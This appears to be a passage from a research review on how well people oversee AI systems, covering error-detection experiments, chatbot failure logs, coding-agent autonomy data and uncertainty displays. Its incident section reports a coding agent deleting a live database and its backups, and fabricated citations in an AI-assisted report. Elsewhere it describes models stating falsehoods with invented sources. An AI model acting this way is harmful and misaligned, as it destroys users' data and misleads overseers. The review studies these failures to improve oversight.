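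The instructions said the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat on the screen also did not match the sound, which should have been another sign that something was wrong.

Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

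Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the errors and missed the other 42%.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. In the last block, this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Judging first did not help, although researchers often recommend it to keep people thinking for themselves. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

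This group may have failed because participants became less confident in their first judgements, even though these were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a system they believed to be 96% accurate began to doubt themselves instead of the system. If so, a system's good reputation could make people abandon correct judgements, even ones they had formed independently.

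The study compares higher with lower reliability, but the more reliable AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the results. It can't show whether people missed a larger share of errors when the AI was better, because that block contained only one error per person. Doctors were poor at overseeing the AI when it was failing, and wrong diagnoses rose from 19% to 42% as it got worse.

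Feedback on patients' outcomes may not be enough to correct this kind of misplaced trust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians and an AI that wrongly divided fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. The outcomes showed that the treatment worked equally well for both groups, but physicians struggled to learn this. Their task was harder than that of the programmers, who saw which of their solutions had failed. The physicians had to infer the AI's error from a series of individual patients, and each patient's result could seem to fit the AI's classification.

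## Records of AI failures in everyday use

People in an experiment know someone is studying them, and they often expect to find mistakes. Records of everyday use avoid this problem, but nobody planted the errors in them, so researchers first have to work out which answers were wrong. The records also show only what people typed or clicked, so an error that someone overlooked can look just like one they noticed and ignored.

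### A hundred thousand ChatGPT conversations

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a project that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for publishing their chats without their names. They drew the sample at random from conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024, after removing immediate refusals, sexual content and attempts to get around the model's rules.

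AI models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, three models checked each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a complaint from the user. Then Claude Opus 4.6 read only a summary of these signals, not the conversation, and decided whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted. Correcting the model, complaining and repeating the request all counted as reactions.

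| Label | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | – |
| Visible: the user reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible: the user did not react | 49,368 | 79% |

About 63% of the conversations therefore contained a failure, and a company that searched for complaints and corrections would find only about a fifth of those failures. A failure could be a false statement, an incomplete answer or an answer that missed the point.

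Potts and Sudhof sorted the failures that drew no reaction into types, and one conversation could include several types. The last column of the table below shows what each definition implies about the user.

| Type | What happens | Does the user know? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The model states something false with certainty | No, the user accepts it |
| Silent mismatch | A plausible answer serves a different goal from the user's | Apparently not |
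| Drift | The conversation moves away from the request | Unclear |
| Walkaway | The user leaves without getting what they needed | Unclear |
| Contradiction unravel | The model reverses an earlier statement without admitting it | Unclear |
| Death spiral | The model repeats itself despite corrections | Yes |
| Partial recovery | The user or the model spots a problem, but only part of it gets fixed | Often |

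An eighth label, for failures that fitted none of these types, applied to only ten conversations.

The confidence trap most resembles the strong translator's reversed clause. The false answers often came with precise details and real-sounding sources, which made them look carefully researched. In a silent mismatch, every sentence may be true. Someone who asks how to end a lease early, for example, might get sound advice on negotiating a renewal. To notice the problem, the user has to compare the answer with what they wanted, because checking the facts would not reveal it.

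The labels are less certain than the large sample suggests. Potts and Sudhof measured agreement between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.84 for the final failure labels, but both models were working from the same summary of signals. When they read the conversations directly, it fell to 0.62. In the first stage, the two models agreed more on whether the user had corrected the AI (0.70) than on whether the AI had made a factual error (0.49).

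### Users who had no chance to react

Users may have noticed some of the failures that this study calls invisible and said nothing. The most common type was the walkaway, which Potts and Sudhof suggest is common because bad answers lead people to leave abruptly. If so, many of those people knew the answer was bad.

In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message. Any failure in such a conversation counts as invisible, because the user could react only in a second message. Invisible failures made up 79% of all failures, but 50% of those in conversations where the user wrote more than once. These figures imply that about 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures, nearly three-quarters, came from users who wrote only once. Some of these users may have believed a false answer, while others may have seen that the answer was useless and tried a search engine.

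The 50% figure also doesn't measure how many failures users missed. People often write again because something went wrong, so longer conversations contain a disproportionate share of the failures that people noticed. Other users may have noticed a problem and carried on without mentioning it, or discovered it only the next day. The study shows that companies can't rely on complaints to find their models' errors, but not how many of those errors users missed.

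### The same prompts with newer models

Potts and Sudhof tested whether the failures were limited to old models by having four newer ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) answer the prompts from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the new ones. The great majority of the new answers' failures were still invisible, and the mix of failure types was similar.

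The test gives evidence that the newer models failed less often, but it can't show whether their errors were harder to notice. No user saw the new answers or could react to them, so the share of invisible failures is uninformative.

It may also have missed some of the newer models' failures. Potts and Sudhof argue that their annotators could reliably find errors in the WildChat conversations because the annotators were much more capable than the models in those conversations. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 didn't have this advantage when judging the newer answers, some of which they had written themselves.

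If the drop is even roughly right, it matters for the third claim, that more errors get past the overseer in total. The newer models failed on less than a quarter as many prompts. Even if users missed all of these failures, fewer would go unnoticed than before, unless users had been catching more than about three-quarters of the old ones. But this assumes that users send the same prompts in the same numbers. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate that daily ChatGPT messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later. Growth on that scale would more than cancel a fourfold fall in the failure rate. People may also bring harder questions to better models.

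An earlier version of the paper addressed the first claim, that cues fade, more directly. Opus 4.6 classified the causes of about 1,000 of the failures. It attributed 20% of visible failures mainly to a lack of ability, compared with 1% to 5% for most of the invisible types. It attributed most of the other failures at least partly to how the model behaved in the conversation, such as guessing what the user meant instead of asking. If these classifications are right, visible failures would tend to disappear first as models become more capable. However, Opus 4.6 also judged that a real gap in ability contributed to 81% of the confidence traps, so better models should produce fewer of those too.

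These judgements were also predictions, and may have been too pessimistic. Opus 4.6 expected the pattern behind 94% of the failures to persist in a much more capable model, yet the failure rate fell by more than three-quarters in the later test. The two samples differed, and a pattern can persist while becoming rarer, but the drop is still a reason to treat the explanations with caution.

### Skilled users and visible failures

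How often users react also depends on how they work. For a follow-up paper, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sampled about 1,000 WildChat conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025. An AI model rated how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot, on four levels from minimal to high. The main analysis covered the 20,969 conversations left after the researchers removed two large groups of unusual ones.

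| | Minimal skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|
| Average task difficulty (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |

Skilled users ran into more failures, which Potts and Sudhof attribute partly to their harder tasks, but they reacted to a far larger share of them. By these figures, an entirely invisible failure occurred in about 21 of every 100 conversations with the least skilled users and 14 with the most skilled. If mixed failures are counted too, the order reverses, and about 26 of every 100 conversations with the most skilled users contained a problem that drew no reaction, compared with 21 for the least skilled.

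This result is partly circular because the model rated users' skill from the same conversations. It treated habits such as refining a request over several messages as signs of high skill, and passive acceptance as a sign of low skill. Users who push back will therefore tend to have both high skill ratings and visible failures. Skill still predicted visibility after Potts and Sudhof adjusted for conversation length, task difficulty and the number of skilful habits, but the adjustment can't make the ratings of skill and visibility independent. A separate test of users' skill before the conversations would be more convincing.

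In the same analysis, failures were more visible in longer conversations and less visible in harder tasks. The second finding is consistent with the concern that competence hides a system's limits, because people give harder tasks to better systems. A company could therefore see fewer complaints after an upgrade even if the new model's errors were no harder to notice on equally difficult tasks.

### How people supervise a coding agent

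Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines oversight of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Newcomers with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

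The two trends can occur together because approval and interruption are different ways of supervising. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and so seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch and step in. Anthropic concludes that good oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action.

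People also lose little by giving up approvals if they hardly read the requests. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* reports an approval rate of 93%. That could reflect the fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, but a careful overseer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how many harmful requests people approved.

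Interruptions are also a poor measure of how many errors users catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have supervised it differently from the start.

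The records therefore show that experienced users remain active, but not that they catch a larger share of errors. In the experiment with silent defects in code, programmers nearly always did some checking but still missed most of them. Software is also easier to check than most work, because people can run it. Anthropic warns that oversight may change more slowly or in another way where checking a job takes as much expertise as doing it.

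Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with a better agent needing less correction. But Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, so an error that neither Claude nor the employee noticed would have counted as a success.

Agents' longest stretches of work without a pause, those at the 99.9th percentile, also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks greater capability can't be the only cause. Growing trust and more ambitious projects probably contributed.

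### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code also limits its own independence by stopping to ask questions. In 500,000 sessions, it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty.

The reasons for stopping were mostly practical:

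| Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Asking about a vague request could prevent the unnoticed misunderstandings that chatbots often cause by guessing what the user wants. But none of the common reasons for stopping to ask is a warning that finished work may be wrong. An agent that misunderstands a billing rule and doesn't detect any ambiguity will continue without asking. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and usage records can't show whether it does. Testing whether systems flag their own mistakes requires tasks with known answers.

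In a separate sample of individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### Errors that spread before anyone noticed

Of the 695 publicly recorded incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 152 involved an error that people failed to notice before it affected later actions or other people. In 114 of these, a person was taking part in each step of the work, so regular involvement did not guarantee that people would catch errors in time.

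In one of these cases, an Australian government department paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 for a report that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. The fabrications looked like ordinary citations, so a reader could find them only by looking up the sources.

When AI agents work more independently, their errors can also end up inside other systems. Lovable's coding agent wrote a login check with reversed logic, which blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. No step in building or publishing the software caught the mistake. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. This might be counted as a single escaped error, but the harm grew with every application that included it.

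In another 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no time to stop it. Highly independent agents caused 54 of them. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, using an access key that had more permissions than it needed. A clearer warning would hardly have helped in so little time, but limiting the key's permissions could have prevented the deletion.

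The researchers warn that such counts describe publicly reported incidents and don't estimate how often each kind of failure happens. The reporting bias is especially strong for undetected errors, because the 152 cases include only those that someone eventually found and reported.

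## Tests of uncertainty displays

An overseer who can't tell which contracts contain a reversed clause could still catch most of these errors if the translator showed how likely each contract was to be wrong. Such a display could replace some of the cues that disappear as a system improves, but only if it distinguished bad work from good and people acted on it.

### Calibration and discrimination

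Suppose the strong translator gets 990 of 1,000 contracts right and displays "99%" on every one. The display is perfectly calibrated, because 99% of the contracts marked "99%" are right, but the office can't use it to tell which ten are wrong.

A second display marks 80 contracts "90%" and the other 920 "99.8%". Eight of the 80 contain an error, and so do two of the 920. This display is also calibrated, but it discriminates much better. Someone who reads only the 80 contracts marked "90%" will come across eight of the ten errors.

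Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure both properties. For calibration, they sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. The error is practically zero for both displays. To measure discrimination, they use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A perfect signal would have an AUC of 1. If ties count as half, the AUC is 0.5 for the first display, which is no better than chance, and 0.86 for the second.

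A third display that marked the same 80 contracts "60%" and the rest "70%" would also have an AUC of 0.86, even though it is very poorly calibrated. The office could use it to decide which contracts to read first, but not how long to spend on them.

Lijo's model of checking shows the benefit of a display that distinguishes doubtful contracts from the rest. The first display gives every contract a 1% chance of being wrong, so the office spends 0.8 minutes on each and misses 8.5 errors per 1,000 contracts. With the second, the office spends 12.3 minutes on each of the 80 doubtful contracts and doesn't check the others. This takes about 16.5 hours instead of 14, but the office misses fewer than three errors.

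### Getting confidence from a language model

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) groups the methods by whether they use token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, or stated confidence.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 100%. For short written answers, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was true, then compared the probabilities of "true" and "false".

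In longer text, token probabilities show how likely the wording is, which may have little to do with whether the content is correct. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) warn in *I'm Not Sure, But* that users may understand uncertainty to mean something else. A translation system that could equally well write "landlord" or "lessor" would appear uncertain about a clause even if it had translated the clause correctly.

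Token probabilities also seem to be less useful for models that reason at length before answering. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested a Gemini model and a Qwen model of this kind, and in four of seven comparisons the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did. The paper attributes this to uncertainty being spread over the whole chain of reasoning, while the measurement covers only part of it.

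Comparing repeated answers works even when the developer doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, but it takes more computation and exposes only the errors that vary from run to run.

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. The 2026 paper finds that the reply reflects how firmly the model has committed to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. On an unusual task, the reply can be misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could judge a writer's age from a text. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on wrong answers. The models that most strongly mistook a style of writing for a sign of age reported confidence of 73% to 88%, so a human who checked only low-confidence answers would have missed these errors.

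All three methods can fail together on unfamiliar input. Suppose a regional contract uses the usual word for "tenant" to mean "landlord". A translation system that has not seen this usage in training may give the wrong word a high probability, repeat it in every run and report that it is sure. Nothing in its training points to another reading, so there is no uncertainty for the methods to detect.

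### Pilots who saw an icing aid's confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display on 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw its current confidence, updated continually.

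Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. The display therefore helped pilots recover from mistakes, in addition to lowering their trust in the aid. However, stalls are only an indirect measure of how many of the aid's errors the pilots noticed. The comparison also doesn't show whether pilots with the display did better than they would have without any aid.

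An inaccurate display can be worse than none. In an experiment on aircraft icing, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with no aid, with a display that described the problem, or with one that told them what to do. Accurate information from either display improved their handling of the ice. With inaccurate information, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially if the display gave commands. A confidence figure would help only if it fell when the advice was wrong, since a high figure would presumably make wrong advice more persuasive.

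### Drivers who saw the car's uncertainty

Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested an uncertainty display on 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw seven bars on the instrument panel that showed how well the car could cope. These drivers trusted the car less and spent more time on other things than drivers without the bars, yet they took control faster when they had to. The bars seem to have helped them judge when they could safely look away.

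In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller and colleagues used a simple symbol to show drivers when the automation was uncertain, while the drivers supervised a simulated car and did other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol kept a larger safety margin, measured as the time left before a collision. They also knew more about the car's fallibility but trusted it more than the control group did, whereas Helldin's display lowered trust. Both displays led to better takeovers, so lower trust is not a reliable sign that a display is working.

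Kunze and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, also found safer takeovers, and eye tracking showed that drivers adjusted where they looked according to the level of uncertainty. But the visual display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. This is a drawback because people use automation partly to free up their attention. An overseer watching several systems would have even less attention to spare.

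These simulator studies show what drivers can do with a useful warning, but a real car might not be able to give one. In the Swedish test-track experiments, the car did not react to a garbage bag in its path. If a car's sensors don't register an obstacle, the car may not show low confidence.

### The Army's transparency panel

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army study of workload, recommends hiding information about the automation by default. In the study, 24 Army aviators did four tasks at once, including tracking a target, managing fuel and answering radio calls. Automation could take over any of the tasks, but it was designed to score only about 80% to 85% of the maximum.

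Each aviator flew four ten-minute sessions. In two of them, a panel showed an estimate of the aviator's workload and the levels at which the automation would step in or hand back a task. The researchers also varied whether the automation took over by itself or only suggested that the aviator switch it on.

Leaving the decision to the aviators clearly improved their understanding of the situation. They scored 0.85 without the panel and 0.82 with it, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 when the automation took over by itself. Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the panel increased workload and made aviators worse at multitasking and at predicting what would happen next.

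The published averages do not support all of this. Aviators scored about 0.63 on the prediction questions with the panel and 0.29 without it, and they also scored higher on multitasking with the panel. They rated their workload after each session at about 61 out of 100 either way. The recommendation to hide the panel therefore needs further evidence.

The study also provides little evidence about uncertainty displays, because the panel showed the aviators' workload and not the automation's confidence in its own work. The automation sometimes made mistakes by design, such as setting the wrong radio channel, but the reported measures don't include how many of these the aviators caught, so the results can't show whether the panel improved error detection. The panel did not significantly change trust.

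### What readers infer from an explanation

Most chatbots show no confidence figure, so users have to judge from the text. Steyvers and colleagues compared people's judgements with the models' token probabilities. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each was right. The questions covered the whole range of model confidence. The table shows the AUC for each model and for its readers.

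| Questions and model | Token probabilities | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Short answers, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the readers. Readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may partly explain this, since the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and someone used to a more accurate chatbot would expect a higher score.

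In a second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations of different lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People trusted the longer explanations more, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may encourage longer explanations, because people tend to prefer detailed answers.

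The researchers then simulated a display that matched the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the judgements in which the two happened to match, such as a low-confidence answer with "I am not sure" or a high-confidence answer with "I am sure". In this subset, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This is evidence that accurate wording helps people recognise probable errors.

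However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. A translation office could still benefit from such a display, because a reader who doubts the translation of a contract can pass it to a specialist.

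### Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but"

People rely more on answers that sound certain. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time, and on those introduced with "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. They relied on "I would answer it's", which doesn't mention certainty, 68% of the time, as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's". Users may therefore assume that a system is fairly confident when its answers don't express uncertainty.

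Kim and colleagues tested expressions of doubt on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some answered without AI, while the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of the groups, half of these answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

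First-person phrases raised people's overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The table shows where the improvement came from.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
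| General group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People failed to catch 67% of the AI's wrong answers when it never expressed doubt and 48% of those that began with "I'm not sure". Even with that warning, they did worse on those questions than people without AI.

The improvement is surprising because the researchers added the phrases at random. The phrases were as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, so they gave no information about which answers were right. They seem to have worked by making people more careful in general, which helps when an AI is wrong half the time.

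The same phrases could do harm if the AI were more reliable. In the first-person group, an expression of doubt raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If these figures held elsewhere, adding the phrase at random would help only if the AI was wrong more than about 26% of the time. For the general phrase, the threshold is about 43%. The underlying estimates are imprecise, but it is clear that as a system becomes more reliable, its warnings must better distinguish wrong answers from right ones to be worth showing.

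Developers may also be reluctant to use such phrases, because people who saw "I'm not sure" were less willing to use the search engine again. Their average rating was 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for those who saw no expression of doubt.

### Confidence for each answer, step or word

Villavicencio and colleagues used a similar task to test displays based on a model's actual confidence. They gave 192 people who had degrees but didn't work in medicine eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display. The others saw a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

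| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays helped people catch more errors. Those who saw the bar or the diagram became less confident in their own answers but no more accurate. Shading the words significantly increased agreement with the AI overall. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as confirmed, although the experiment didn't test this.

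The diagram also led people to check less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and searched the web less often. They may have felt that the diagram made checking unnecessary. For an overseer, this could be worse than having no display, because outside sources can reveal errors that the model makes with high confidence.

The confidence figures were probably part of the problem, since they can stay high even when this kind of model is wrong. The researchers wanted the displays to be realistic, so they did not choose answers for which the figures were informative. The trial therefore doesn't show that people would ignore a signal that distinguished well between right and wrong answers. It also used a small model from 2024. Stronger models might produce better signals, but the task of judging a writer's age shows that this isn't guaranteed.

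### When people stop heeding warnings

Many chatbots carry a permanent warning such as "AI can make mistakes". It gives no information about any particular answer, so users lose little by learning to ignore it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings work better. They randomly assigned 500 people to see a standard disclaimer or one of four sets of cards about the risks of language models. Some cards dealt with health, and some explained how the risks arise. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

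The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and cards about health reduced it further. But they did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. People who scored higher on two questions about AI did become more confident, while those who scored lower mainly lost trust. The experiment measured attitudes and did not ask people to find errors, so it shows only that the warnings lowered trust. Lowering trust could still be useful, because people who knew less about AI started with more trust in it.

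A warning on individual answers gives people more reason to pay attention, but it has the same problem with false alarms as the overseer in the detection model. Of the 80 contracts the display marked as doubtful, one in ten contained an error. If the translator improved until only one contract in 1,000 was wrong, and the display still marked 80 per 1,000 and caught 80% of the errors, only one marked contract in a hundred would contain an error. To keep the rate at one in ten, the display would have to mark only eight contracts per 1,000 and still catch the same share of errors.

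Too many warnings can be a problem even when they are true. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 whose engine broke apart after take-off from Singapore in 2010. Debris damaged many of its systems, and the crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts that often listed the same actions again. They eventually set those actions aside and worked out what was still functioning, which allowed them to plan a safe landing. Ignoring the warnings was sensible because the alert system could not adapt its instructions to the situation as a whole.

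Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada (2020) proposed showing a cue only when a person seems to trust a system too much or too little, rather than continuously. In their experiment, people who received any of the cues calibrated their trust better than those who received none. This approach could reduce the number of warnings, but the system would still need a good estimate of its own reliability to detect excessive trust. If it misread a contract but rated its answer as reliable, it would not show a cue.

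## Tests of systems that flag their own limits

A confidence display leaves the overseer to decide which outputs to check. A system can also make part of that decision itself, either by abstaining or by self-flagging, which means handing over its work with a warning that something may be wrong, incomplete or outside its competence. Either would suit an office that can't check every contract, as long as the system abstains on or flags the right ones.

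### Answering less to be wrong less often

A system that declines the tasks where its confidence is lowest makes fewer errors but leaves more work for someone else. Suppose a model with perfectly calibrated confidence answers 1,000 questions, 500 of them with 95% confidence, 300 with 80% and 200 with 40%.

| Confidence required to answer | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
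| None | 1,000 | 795 | 205 | 20.5% |
| Above 50% | 800 | 715 | 85 | 10.6% |
| Above 90% | 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |

Declining to answer the 200 most doubtful questions nearly halves the error rate but loses 80 right answers. Declining another 300 halves it again, but loses 240 right answers to avoid 60 wrong ones. That is worth doing only if a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as losing a right one.

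Declining questions lowers a model's error rate only if the model can tell which ones it is likely to get wrong. A model that declined at random would be wrong on 20.5% of the questions it answered, however few it answered. Even if its confidence figures were accurate, it couldn't get its error rate below 5%, because there is no group of questions on which it does better than on the rest.

### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

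Now suppose that the system answers everything and flags doubtful outputs. The flag catches 80% of errors and wrongly marks 5% of correct outputs. For 10,000 outputs, the results depend heavily on how many are wrong:

| Outputs that are wrong | Wrong and flagged | Right but flagged | Flags that are correct | Errors not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 450 | 64% | 200 |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 |
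| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 2 |

The flag works equally well in every row, but its warnings become less believable as errors become rarer. The same happens with a confidence display.

An overseer may mistakenly stop reading flags after finding that six in seven are false. At the 1% error rate, a flagged output is still about 65 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, and the overseer has fewer than half as many flags to read as before.

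At a 1% error rate, an overseer who ignored every flag and caught nothing by other means would miss 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. At a 10% rate, an overseer who caught every flagged error would still miss the 200 that weren't flagged. When errors are rare, a larger share of flags are false alarms, so overseers may dismiss them and miss a larger share of errors, but a tenfold fall in errors more than makes up for this. A smaller improvement might not. If the error rate only halved, to 5%, an overseer who ignored every flag would miss 500 errors, although 46% of the flags would then be correct and so harder to dismiss.

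### A rule for when to ask for help

The designer still has to decide how doubtful a system should be before it asks for help. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) set this threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Their program, KnowNo, controls a robot that follows plain-language instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave". If there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot should ask which bowl the person means.

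The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each letter a probability.
2. Before using the robot, the researchers collect N example situations and label the right option in each. The score for a situation is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
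3. They choose a failure rate ε that they can accept, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This score is q.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 400 examples and an accepted failure rate of 15%, q is the 341st-lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option the model rates at least 20% likely. The robot would ask about the bowls if the model gave the plastic one 55% and the metal one 30%, but not if the model gave the plastic one 90%.

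The method guarantees a probability of at least 1 − ε that the right option will be among those kept. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Ren and colleagues also made the threshold slightly stricter, to be 99% confident that the guarantee held for the examples they had collected.

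One test of KnowNo used a mobile robot in an office kitchen. Without help, the robot chose the right plan 62% of the time. With KnowNo, it did so 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. A simpler rule, which kept adding options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, needed help in 81% of cases to do equally well. The robot completed the task only 76% of the time with KnowNo, because KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan and not whether the robot can carry it out.

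When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the program still met its target by asking for help in 86% of cases. The weaker model led the robot to ask more often, as an overseer would want. By the same logic, a stronger model should ask less often but fail about as often, because the user has fixed the failure rate. As with the sensible checker in Lijo's model, the improvement saves effort but doesn't reduce errors, at least until the model can beat the target without help.

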